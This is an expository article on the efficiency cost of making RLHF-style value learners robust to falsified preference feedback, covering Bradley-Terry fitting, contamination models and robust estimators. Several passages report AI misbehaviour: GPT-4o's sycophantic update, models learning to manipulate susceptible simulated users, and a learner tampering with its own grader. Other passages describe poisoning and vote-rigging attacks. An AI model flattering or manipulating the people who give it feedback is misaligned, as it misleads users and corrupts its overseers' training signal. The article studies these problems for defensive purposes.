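# The cost in learning efficiency of making value learners resistant to manipulation

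## Learning values from feedback that some people may falsify

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their feedback and acts on what it infers. Chatbots are a familiar example. Labelers, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, look at two answers to the same question and say which is better. Developers fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to many thousands of these comparisons, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) describe it in *Alignment Tampering* as the standard method for aligning large language models with human preferences.

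Some labelers make mistakes, and a few may lie. Developers can guard against that, for instance by discarding answers that fit badly with the rest. But honest people also give such answers, so discarding them loses some good information. How much is lost depends on who is falsifying the feedback and on what counts as a loss.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most of this work starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison. Say that option A has reward r(A) for a labeler and option B has reward r(B). The probability that the labeler picks A is then

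P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal rewards, the model predicts that people choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, they choose A 95% of the time. The model therefore already allows for inconsistent people, especially when the rewards are close. Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

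Developers observe the picks and want to infer the rewards, so they use the formula in reverse. They do this by maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the reward function under which the recorded picks would have been most probable. A computer finds that function by minimizing a sum with one term per comparison, the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward function assigns to the labeler's pick. A pick with an assigned probability of 95% adds 0.05 to the sum and the opposite pick would add 3.0, so a surprising pick affects the fit much more than an expected one. The procedure does not check whether the picks are sincere, but if they follow the Bradley-Terry model, the estimate converges on the true rewards, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) credits to a large body of statistical work.

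Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how fast the estimate converges. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, so the learner has to estimate d weights. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), and no other method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. This rate follows mostly from how averages behave. The average of n coin tosses differs from the true rate by about 1/√n, so its squared error is about 1/n. When the learner estimates d weights from the same n comparisons, the squared errors add up to roughly d/n, which makes the overall error about √(d/n).

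Rearranging the formula gives the sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. It grows in proportion to d, the number of features, divided by the square of the error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, while doubling the number of features takes only twice as many. The constant factor grows as rewards spread further apart, because a choice that was nearly certain in advance carries little information.

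Even when everyone is honest, a learner's error may not shrink as it gets more feedback, so a persistent error is not by itself evidence of lying. Zhu and colleagues measure the error along the directions that the comparisons cover. They also construct a case with four options in which a learner that picks the option with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has.

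### Where bad feedback comes from

Random mistakes are the mildest problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the rate of flipped labels at 5 to 20% in most real data. If every pick flips with the same probability ε, whatever its content, each preference's distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At ε = 10%, for example, a true 80% preference shows up as 74%. A developer who knows ε can correct for this by dividing by the same factor, but the learner still needs more data. For close comparisons it needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many picks, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10% and 2.8 times at 20%, and the number grows without limit as ε approaches 50%, where the labels carry no information.

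Real carelessness may be less uniform than that. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then, 200 times, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of these cases they didn't object, and many defended the swapped answer. On the ordinary comparisons, they agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time. It is hard to model choices this unstable as a fixed preference plus a known error rate.

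An adversary who controls a fixed share of the data poses a different problem, because the adversary chooses which answers to falsify. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who inspects the whole data set and rewrites up to a fraction ε of it, called the contamination fraction, altering the picks, the recorded behavior, or both. For a contractor who supplies one label in twenty, ε would be 5%. The survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues in which poisoning 5% of the preference data was enough to bias a model for or against entities the attacker chose.

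The adversary may instead be limited to a fixed number of false answers, however much honest data comes in. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) formalizes this with an adversary who sees each honest label, decides whether to flip it, and may flip at most C labels in all. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, is a concrete case. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated adding rigged votes to about 1.7 million genuine ones. An attacker who votes only when the favored model appears may need more than 10,000 rigged votes or interactions to raise it a single place. But the site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all votes jointly, so a vote between any two models shifts the standing of the rest, and an attacker who exploits this can raise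 the model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes.

Rankings are easy to change. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, without falsifying any, changes which model comes first. The top two scores were nearly tied, however, and a learner that confuses two nearly equal options loses very little. Small-scale manipulation can do more damage elsewhere. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, show that a single ordinary user, using only prompts, upvotes and downvotes, can implant false facts in a model that trains on user feedback, and that the change then reaches everyone who uses the model.

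Labelers can also misreport to get their way, without meaning any harm. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Some participants knew that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, people changed their choices to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they stood to benefit. They continued to do this in a later session, after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. A learner that treated those choices as ordinary behavior would have misjudged how the players normally act.

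Such a labeler's lies, unlike a saboteur's, depend on the rule for combining answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. A developer who changes the rule therefore also changes which false answers benefit an annotator.

The last source of false feedback is the learner itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that such feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, though the update also included several other changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when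 Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users. Even when only 2% of them were open to manipulation, the trained model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others.

Hahm and colleagues isolated the mechanism in an experiment where every label was sincere but the learner still acquired a preference that nobody held. They prepared a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers did not, then had a grader choose between answers based on quality. RLHF raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, even though the grader preferred the answer without it 79% of the time when the content was similar.

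### What a defense can cost

Suppose honest people split evenly between two options, A and B, and 50 of the first 1,000 answers come from people who always pick B. As more answers come in, such people could remain 5% of the total, or there could only ever be 50 of them. The figures show the error in the estimated support for A in each case, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Typical chance error | Shift if 5% always pick B | Shift if 50 people always pick B |
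|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.0025 |

The constant column shows an error floor, which is the error that remains however much feedback of the same kind the learner collects. A good method can keep this floor low. The effect of fifty false answers, by contrast, fades from the estimate as feedback accumulates. But if the learner acts while it learns, it may choose badly in the meantime. The value it loses this way (its regret) can rise in proportion to the number of false answers, and this loss does not appear in the final estimate.

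A robust method also needs extra data when all the feedback is truthful. Statisticians usually express this as relative efficiency, a ratio of sample sizes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives an example using a technique that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The defender expected 48,000 flipped labels when there were none, and trimmed 30% of a clean data set. The trained model ended up at a distance of 0.018 from the target, compared with 0.007 for a gentler defense that kept all the pairs but gave suspect ones less weight. Trimming removes the most influential pairs, so the remaining data is no longer a fair sample, and collecting more may not fix that. If the 30% had been removed at random, collecting about 1.4 times as much data would have made up for the loss.

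Making a method strategyproof, so that no labeler can gain by misreporting, can also reduce welfare, even with unlimited data and no false answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with k labelers, and without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do as badly as 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. For example, a method that follows one labeler and ignores the others needs comparisons from only one person and gives nobody a reason to lie, but with ten labelers who disagree, it may deliver only a tenth of the best achievable average.

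Resisting falsified feedback also takes extra computation. Mandal and colleagues build their defenses on top of an existing robust learning routine. When the data covers all relevant behavior well, one run of the routine is enough. Under a weaker condition on the data, the number of runs grows like d⁵/ε³, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of contaminated data. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the runs by 32. Halving the contaminated fraction multiplies them by eight, because the method then aims for a smaller error.

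A method can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another because each measure assumes a different situation. The premium applies when nobody lies, while the error floor applies when some people lie and data is unlimited. The 1 − 2ε correction for random mistakes adds no premium when ε is zero and leaves no floor when labels are flipped at random at a known rate, but an adversary will avoid flipping them at random. Trimming helps against some adversaries but does little about a learner that steers its own teachers, because the teachers' labels are sincere and there are no lies to remove. Hahm and colleagues tried several existing remedies on their tampering model and found none that fully solved the problem without making the answers worse.

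The word "robust" can mislead here because two traditions use it differently, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. Robust statistics deals with data corrupted before the learner saw it. It looks for a plausible clean version of that data, which tends to mean giving less weight to answers that fit badly. Distributionally robust optimization prepares for changes that come after learning. It minimizes the loss on the worst data set close to the observed one, which tends to mean giving badly fitting answers more weight. If some of those answers are lies, a learner that protects itself against future change may give the lies more influence.

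## What a robust estimator costs when all feedback is truthful

Statisticians first studied this loss of efficiency in repeated measurements, where one reading may lie far from the rest because somebody misread an instrument. For about a century they treated the decision to drop such a reading as a test of whether it was genuine. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, argued that a rule for dropping readings is more like fire insurance. The premium is the percentage by which the rule raises the variance of the estimate when every reading is good, and the protection is the amount by which it lowers the error when some readings are bad. Someone who finds the premium moderate and the protection good can adopt the rule without knowing exactly how likely bad readings are.

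A premium of 2% means that the estimator needs 2% more readings to match the precision of a plain average, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of readings. Anscombe calculated the cut-off that corresponds to a given premium when good readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known standard deviation. In a large sample, the premium is roughly the share of the total variance that comes from readings beyond the cut-off. A 2% premium corresponds to a cut-off of 3.14 standard deviations, which discards about 1 good reading in 585. A 1% premium corresponds to a cut-off of 3.37, which Wright recommended in 1884 because it would do little damage to good data.

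The 2% rule reliably catches a bad reading only if it is off by about five standard deviations or more. The error has to be larger still when the same readings are used to estimate many quantities, because the bad reading pulls the fit toward itself. With 100 readings and 80 quantities, the error needed rises from 5.1 to 12.8 standard deviations. The rule protects even less with three readings and an unknown standard deviation. It then drops an extreme reading only if that reading is more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme is, and Anscombe called the rule in this case "utterly useless and absurd".

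Anscombe also assumed that bad readings are independent accidents, but someone who falsifies feedback on purpose can keep each false answer inside the cut-off. This doesn't affect the premium, which concerns clean data.

### Relative efficiency and influence

The easiest way to compare how much extra data robust estimators need is relative efficiency, which is the number of readings the best estimator needs divided by the number another estimator needs for the same accuracy. For normally distributed readings, the best estimator is the ordinary average. The median has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64%, so it needs 1,571 readings where the average needs 1,000, which is 57% more. It needs more because it uses only whether each reading lies above or below it and ignores how far away the reading is, which is also why an absurd reading can't move it far.

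The influence function describes how much a reading can shift an estimate. Suppose we replace a fraction of a very large clean sample with readings at some value y. The influence of a reading at y is the resulting shift in the estimate divided by that fraction, in the limit as the fraction shrinks to zero. In a sample of n, one extra reading at y moves the estimate by about its influence divided by n.

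A reading's influence on the average is its distance from the true mean, so it has no upper limit. Its influence on the median is 1.253 standard deviations up or down, however far out the reading lies. The influence function also determines how much efficiency a robust estimator loses on clean readings, because the variance of an estimate is about the mean squared influence of those readings, divided by n. The median's variance is therefore about 1.253², or 1.57, times that of the average.

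### Huber's estimator and its tuning

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed an estimator that lies between the average and the median. It leaves readings within c standard deviations of the estimate unchanged and clips any reading farther out to that distance. Equivalently, it minimizes a loss that grows with the square of the distance up to c and linearly beyond it. Gagnon and Wang (2023), in *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science*, show that this is ordinary maximum likelihood under the assumption that readings are normally distributed in the middle, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. They give 1.345 as the common choice of c, with 95% efficiency.

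That percentage follows from a short calculation. Let z be a reading's distance from the truth, in standard deviations, and let ψ(z) be the same distance after clipping at c. Huber's estimate is the value at which the clipped distances of all readings from it add up to zero. If the estimate is off by a small amount e, each clipped distance changes by about e times the slope of ψ. The sum can therefore be zero only if e is close to the average of ψ(z) divided by the average slope. The slope is 1 inside the cut-off and 0 outside, so its average is the probability that a clean reading falls inside. This gives the variance relative to that of the average:

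V(c) = E[min(z², c²)] / P(|z| ≤ c)²

The efficiency is 1/V(c). Arias-Castro and Zheng (2020) derive the same expression in a more general setting in *Template Matching and Change Point Detection by M-estimation*, but they use "relative efficiency" for V rather than 1/V. At c = 1.345, V's numerator is 0.710 and its denominator is 0.675, so V is 1.053 and the learner needs about 5% more data. V approaches 1.571, the median's value, as c shrinks to zero, and approaches 1 as c grows.

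| Tuning constant c | Clean readings clipped | Greatest influence of one reading (standard deviations) | Readings needed to match 1,000 for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | all | 1.25 | 1,571 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.31 | 1,263 |
| 1 | 32% | 1.46 | 1,107 |
| 1.345 | 18% | 1.64 | 1,053 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 2.10 | 1,010 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.01 | 1,000 |
| no clipping (the average) | none | unlimited | 1,000 |

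Going from the average to c = 2 puts a firm limit on every reading's influence and requires only 1% more data. Going from c = 1.345 to the median lowers the limit by only a quarter and raises the extra data required from 5% to 57%, which is hard to justify if the only goal is to limit the influence of a single reading.

At the usual threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, the estimator clips 18% of good readings but wastes only 5% of the data, because a clipped reading keeps its direction and most of its distance. A learner that instead discarded every reading beyond the threshold, and recomputed the average until the set of kept readings stopped changing, would need about 2.6 times as much data as one that used the ordinary average. The window of kept readings moves with the estimate, so it tends to preserve any error the estimate already has.

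These figures are for large samples. For samples of 20, *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) cites 1985 calculations by a different Wu of the efficiency loss, which was 4.8% for an estimator of Hampel's, 11.2% for one of Tukey's and 17.0% for Huber's. The ranking means little unless the three were tuned alike. The paper also tests robust neural-network estimators on 20,000 clean data sets of 20 readings each. The efficiency loss was between 3.3% and 9.0% when calculated from the networks' own estimates of their variance. Their average error was only 0.1 to 0.2% worse, so most of the loss came from greater stated uncertainty and hardly any from lower accuracy.

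### Why the best bounded rule clips

Huber's rule is the solution to a problem posed by Frank Hampel, who introduced the influence function. Among estimators whose influence function never exceeds a bound b, it has the smallest variance on clean data, so the compromise it makes is not arbitrary.

Let I(z) denote the influence of a reading z standard deviations from the truth. If every reading shifts by a small amount, the estimate should shift by the same amount, which requires z·I(z) to average 1 over clean data. Hampel's problem is to minimize the average of I(z)² subject to that condition and the bound.

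For any number a, the average of (I(z) − a·z)² equals the average of I(z)² minus 2a plus a². The extra terms don't depend on I, so the same function minimizes both averages. The average of (I(z) − a·z)² is easy to minimize because each value of z can be handled separately. The minimizer is a·z clipped to the bound, so it equals a·z wherever the bound allows and the nearest permitted value, b or −b, everywhere else. The condition on the average of z·I(z) then fixes a, and the result is Huber's estimator with its cut-off at b/a.

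Without a bound, the minimum is reached at I(z) = z, the influence function of the ordinary average, which is unbounded. An estimator with no premium must have this same influence function, so any estimator with bounded influence has a premium. The table shows the lowest possible premium at each bound.

Huber had reached the same rule by considering an adversary who replaces a fixed share of normal data with readings from any symmetric distribution (recounted in Fan, Wang and Zhong, 2016, *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models*). With c suited to that share, his estimator has the smallest worst-case variance of all estimators that shift by the same amount as the data when every reading shifts equally. The symmetry is a big assumption, because people who falsify feedback usually want to push the result in one direction.

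### Picks instead of measurements

Labelers supply picks, which behave differently from measurements. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the most surprising picks have the most influence, because each pick shifts the estimated difference in rewards in its favor with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave that pick.

If a developer caps each choice's pull on the estimate at 0.5, the cap weakens only the surprising choices. Clipping normally distributed readings, by contrast, adds no bias on average because errors in the two directions cancel. If the true difference in rewards is 3, the capped estimate settles at about 3.7 even with unlimited honest feedback, so the learner becomes overconfident about what people prefer.

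The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, for which statisticians have developed robust methods since the 1980s. These methods can include a correction term that makes the estimate right when feedback is truthful. With a single pair of options, though, the correction completely undoes the clipping, because any rule that is right on average for yes-or-no answers has to reproduce the observed share of picks. The robust method then learns as efficiently as the ordinary one but gives no protection against manipulation.

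A learner can protect itself against false picks only where different comparisons inform the same weights. The picks that move a weight most are surprising ones between options that differ greatly in the corresponding feature. Reducing the influence of such comparisons limits how much one false pick can change the weight, but the learner also loses information from honest picks whose influence is reduced.

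### Estimators that seem to avoid the premium

In 1977 Rudolf Beran studied an estimator that appears to protect against manipulated data without losing efficiency when the data are truthful. It smooths the data into an estimated distribution, then chooses the model closest to that distribution in Hellinger distance. This distance depends on how much two distributions overlap. The overlap is the square root of the product of their densities, added up over all values. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common.

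If a fraction ε of the data sits far from the rest, the data's overlap with the true model is √(1 − ε), and its overlap with a model centered on the bad data is at most √ε. The true model therefore fits better as long as ε is below one half. On clean data, the estimator is as accurate as maximum likelihood in the limit of large samples. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fully efficient, with a breakdown point (the fraction of bad data at which an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong) of one half in specific settings.

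This is consistent with Hampel's result, because for normal data Beran's estimator has the same unbounded influence function as the average. Roy and colleagues note that the members of a family of estimators share one influence function but differ greatly in robustness. The influence function describes the effect of only a vanishingly small amount of contamination, so it is a poor guide to what happens when 10% of the data is bad. Whether robustness requires a loss of efficiency depends on which kind of robustness one wants.

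Beran's estimator requires a good model of how honest data is distributed and, for continuous data, a choice of how much to smooth. It helps least with repeated choices between two options. If false answers move A's share from 60% to 65%, the estimator can't distinguish the result from honest data from people who choose A 65% of the time.

Another way to avoid the extra variance is to let the tuning constant c grow as data accumulates. Fan and colleagues prove that if c increases without limit, the variance of Huber's estimator approaches that of the average for any distribution with a finite variance. This suits data with rare natural extremes. But the estimator loses its protection against an adversary who controls a fixed share ε of the data, because the bad readings can shift the estimate by about ε times c, which keeps growing.

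In the same July 2026 paper, Roy and colleagues look for the best possible tradeoff for a large class of minimum divergence estimators, which choose the model closest to the data by some measure of distance. In this class, the measure depends on two numbers, α and β, and on a generating function. According to their main theorems, for any fixed α and β and any required breakdown point, the generating function with the lowest worst-case variance is a power function whose exponent does not depend on the model or the kind of contamination.

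The optimality has not been proved, because the argument for it uses a variance formula that omits a term involving the second derivative of the generating function. The paper's own influence function includes that term. As a result, the paper lists variances of 0.243 and 0.047 for two supposedly optimal estimators of the scale of a gamma distribution, both below the theoretical minimum of 0.5. Restoring the missing term gives variances of about 0.58 and 0.69.

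The omitted term is zero for the density power divergence estimator, an older member of the class, so the omission doesn't affect the paper's figures for it. With α at 0.5, the estimator's variance is 0.645, an increase of 29%, and it broke down at 25% contamination in the experiments. With α at 1, the increase is 61%, and it broke down at 35% contamination. For problems like estimating the center of a distribution, the choice of generating function makes no difference.

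### The price of surviving 50% contamination

Some estimators are designed to withstand contamination of up to half the data even when the readings' spread is unknown. One of these, the S-estimator, picks the center that minimizes a robust measure of the spread around it. The common version uses a function devised by John Tukey, in which a reading's pull on the estimate first rises with distance from the center and then falls smoothly to zero. For the estimator to withstand 50% contamination, the pull has to reach zero at about 1.55 standard deviations. The general variance formula then gives an efficiency of 29%, so the learner needs about 3.5 times as much data to match the precision of the average.

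Least trimmed squares averages the half of the readings that lie closest together. According to Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, its efficiency on clean normal data is only about 7%, so it needs roughly 14 times as much data as an ordinary average to be equally precise.

Victor Yohai's MM-estimator, introduced in 1987, avoids most of this loss of efficiency by working in two stages. It first runs an S-estimator to get a safe starting point and a measure of the spread. It then keeps that measure fixed and refines the estimate with a much gentler version of Tukey's function, which ignores only readings beyond 4.685 standard deviations. That setting has 95% efficiency, so a learner needs about 5% more data, and the final estimate keeps the 50% breakdown point of the first stage. The S-estimator's high inefficiency therefore comes from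 doing everything in one step.

Klooster and Nielsen object to choosing estimators this way. The constants 1.345 and 4.685 come from a calculation that assumes no contamination, while the breakdown point concerns a fixed share of contamination. An estimator can be efficient on clean data and have a high breakdown point, yet still do badly when, say, 20% of the data is false, because neither measure describes that case.

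The simulations used samples of 400 readings, a fifth of them bad and placed three standard deviations beyond the largest good one. When the spread of the good readings was known, the average was off by 1.18 standard deviations, Huber's estimator by 0.42 and the median by 0.32, while Tukey's estimator had no measurable bias. Huber's and Tukey's estimators both had 95% efficiency on clean data, so the same loss of efficiency gave very different protection. Tukey's estimator lost its advantage over Huber's when the bad readings lay only one standard deviation beyond the largest good one and the spread had to be estimated from the contaminated data. Both then had errors of about 0.50.

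Least trimmed squares did best in that harder case, with an error of 0.002, even though it is very inefficient when it discards half of a clean sample. In these simulations it estimated from the data how many readings to discard. Klooster and Nielsen conclude that an estimator with low efficiency on clean data may be the better choice under contamination. But their simulations favor methods that discard extremes, because every bad reading lies beyond all the good ones, and a person who falsifies feedback has no reason to make it that extreme.

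## The error that more feedback cannot remove

False feedback does the most lasting damage when it looks honest, because no rule can then identify it and collecting more feedback does not remove the error it causes. The size of this error floor depends on the share of the feedback an adversary controls and on whether the adversary can also remove honest answers.

### Adding false answers and replacing honest ones

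Huber's 1964 work also introduced the standard model of contamination. Each item comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution H with probability ε, so the learner sees data from

(1 − ε)·P + ε·H

The adversary chooses H freely but cannot control which items are honest. A contractor who labels a random tenth of the comparisons is in this position, since the other nine tenths are unaffected.

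Someone who can edit the stored data has more power, because they can see the honest items before acting and remove some of them. In the strong contamination model, which Kamath (2024) describes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, the adversary inspects all n honest items and replaces any εn of them. Mandal and colleagues consider this kind of attacker.

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that adversaries who only add items are equivalent whether or not they see the sample first, and *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends this to adversaries who remove or replace items. The number of samples a learner needs can still differ sharply between the two kinds of adversary, as *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds for the task of testing a mean.

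Being able to remove honest items roughly doubles an adversary's power. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how many samples a learner needs to tell two known distributions apart. Up to a constant factor, the learner needs no more samples against an adversary who can both add and remove a share ε than against one who can only add a share 2ε. They also prove that the 2 in 2ε cannot be lowered in general.

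### Why a floor exists

Suppose that two different truths would produce honest data with distributions p and q. The total variation distance between them, t, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If t is small, an adversary can make the two truths look identical:

1. For each possible answer, take the larger of its probabilities under p and q. These larger values add up to 1 + t.
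2. Divide them all by 1 + t, which gives a proper distribution, M.
3. M contains a complete copy of p, scaled down by 1 + t, and a remainder that makes up a share t/(1 + t) of the total. It contains a copy of q in the same way.
4. If ε equals t/(1 + t), the adversary can supply exactly the missing remainder under either truth. The learner then sees M in both cases.

With unlimited feedback, the learner would know M exactly, but M fits both truths equally well. Any estimate the learner makes is therefore off by at least half the distance between the truths under at least one of them. An adversary with a larger share can cause the same error by answering honestly some of the time.

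Rearranging step 4 gives t = ε/(1 − ε), so an adversary with 10% of the data can hide any difference of up to 11.1% in total variation. An adversary who can replace chosen items can hide 20%, by moving each distribution halfway toward the other. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) uses the first of these limits to prove a lower bound on the error in any estimation problem. The argument makes no assumption about the learner's method or computing power. The learner can reduce its error below this bound only by using information other than the answers themselves, such as who gave them.

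### The median with 10% bad readings

Take honest readings that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let 10% of all readings be false. The adversary pushes the median furthest by placing every false reading on the same side, say above it. Half of all the data must lie below the median, and only honest readings do. The worst bias b therefore solves

0.9·Φ(b) = 0.5

where Φ(b) is the probability that an honest reading lies less than b above the true value. This makes Φ(b) 0.556 and b about 0.14 standard deviations. Loh (2025) derives the general formula in *Short course on robust statistics*.

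The median's chance error on clean data is about 1.25/√n. At about 80 readings this is 0.14, the same size as the error that more feedback cannot remove. The squares of the two errors add, so the typical total error is about 0.20. Quadrupling the data would normally halve the total error, but here it only lowers it to 0.16, and no amount of data brings it below 0.14.

| Share of false readings | Worst bias of the median (standard deviations) | Readings at which chance error equals the bias |
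|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 9,800 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 360 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 80 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 15 |

An adversary who can choose which readings to replace will replace the lowest ones with high ones. If 10% are replaced, the median moves to the 60th percentile of the honest distribution, which is 0.25 standard deviations too high.

Under Huber's model, no estimator has a lower error floor than the median. Two normal distributions whose centers are 0.28 apart differ by 11.1% in total variation, and an adversary who controls 10% of the data can hide exactly that much difference. Any estimate of the center is therefore off by at least 0.14 for one of the two distributions. With unlimited data, the median is never off by more than that.

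Martin and Zamar (1991) start from this result of Huber's in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location* and point out that the median may be too inefficient on clean data for some uses. Huber's estimator with c = 1.345 loses much less efficiency on clean data, but its worst bias at 10% contamination is about 0.18. In this worst case, the median is more accurate than Huber's estimator from about 40 readings on. If an adversary does control a tenth of the data, the bias therefore soon matters more than the lost efficiency.

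The false readings that make 0 and 0.28 indistinguishable look like ordinary readings. If the truth is 0, they are most common about 1.1 standard deviations above it, and 98% lie within three. This explains why some estimators did so much better in Klooster and Nielsen's simulations, where every bad reading lay beyond all the good ones. Klooster and Nielsen prove that Tukey's estimator converges on the truth if the bad readings are few enough and lie ever further out as the sample grows. The median and Huber's estimator do not converge even then, because distant readings still have a limited influence on them. A learner can eventually ignore bad readings that lie far from the good ones, but the error floor remains when the two are mixed together.

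### What the breakdown point leaves out

The breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted readings at which the worst-case bias becomes infinite. For the average of n readings it is 1/n, because one absurd value can move the average anywhere. For the median it is one half, and Loh notes that no estimator that shifts along with the data can exceed this.

An estimate can be inaccurate well below its breakdown point. The median's breakdown point is 50%, but with 40% of the readings false it can already be off by 0.97 standard deviations. The error grows slowly as the fraction of false readings, ε, approaches 50%. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the median's squared error by a multiple of log(1/(1 − 2ε)), and even at 49% contamination the worst bias is only 2.1 standard deviations.

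The standard definition doesn't fit preferences well, because a share of support lies between 0 and 100%, so an estimate of it can't be infinitely wrong. Chen and colleagues use a modified version, the smallest contamination that can move an estimate by more than a chosen amount. For a learner that has to pick one of two options, the relevant amount is whatever reverses the choice, and contamination far below 50% can be enough to do that.

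### One preference that 60% of people share

Suppose 60% of truthful answers favor option A over option B, and the learner picks whichever option gets more support. The last column gives the approximate number of comparisons the learner needs for a 95% chance of picking A.

| What happens to the answers | A's share in the data | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 65 |
| A random 10% of labels flip | 58% | 103 |
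| An adversary replaces a random 10% with votes for B | 54% | 420 |
| An adversary replaces a random sixth with votes for B | 50% | no number suffices |
| An adversary picks 10% of the labels, all votes for A, and flips them | 50% | no number suffices |

Random flips raise the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 1.6, and the adversary who replaces a random 10% raises it more than sixfold. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of A's lead over an even split, and the adversary cuts that lead from ten points to four. The adversary's votes all go the same way, so they reduce the lead more than random flips, which affect votes for both options and partly cancel.

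When the adversary supplies one sixth of the labels, A's share falls from 60% to five sixths of 60%, which is half. The indistinguishability argument gives the same threshold, because a population that favors A by 60 to 40 and one that favors B by 60 to 40 differ by 20% in total variation, and ε/(1 − ε) reaches 20% when ε is one sixth. An adversary who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip only 10% of them, because each flip takes a vote from A and gives it to B.

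A learner that picks the right option may be unable to tell that it is right. Suppose it sees 54% support for A and knows that 10% of the answers may be false. Support for A among the honest answers could be anywhere from 49%, if the false answers all favor A, to 60%, if they all favor B. The learner can't rule out an honest majority for B until A's share of the data exceeds 55%. If the adversary votes for B, A passes that threshold only when its true support is more than 61%.

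The number of comparisons needed rises steeply near the threshold. When the adversary replaces 15% of the answers, A's share is 51% and the learner needs about 100 times as many comparisons as it would with truthful answers. At 16%, it needs about 650 times as many. At 17%, A's share is 49.8%, so additional feedback makes the learner more likely to pick B.

Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that in other problems too, a change that is tiny even relative to ε can greatly increase the number of samples needed to tell some pairs of distributions apart. If a developer designs the test for slightly less contamination than there is, it can end up no better than guessing as the data grows. Assuming slightly too much contamination is safer but can require many more samples. Contamination never raises the number of samples by more than a constant factor if it amounts to at most about one bad item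 in the sample the test would need with clean data.

Kamath notes that knowing the exact contamination fraction ε usually doesn't matter much when the learner only has to estimate a mean. It can matter more when the learner has to choose between two options, because a small rise in ε can reverse the choice but makes an estimate only slightly worse.

### When collecting more data stops paying

A value learner usually estimates many weights at once. For the mean of normal data with d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best achievable squared error is, up to constant factors,

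d/n + ε²

Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can beat this rate, and that a generalization of the median, also due to Tukey, achieves it when contamination is below 20%. The first term is the ordinary chance error, which has the same form as the rate Zhu and colleagues derived for clean comparisons. The second term, whose square root Kamath calls the "cost of contamination", doesn't depend on n.

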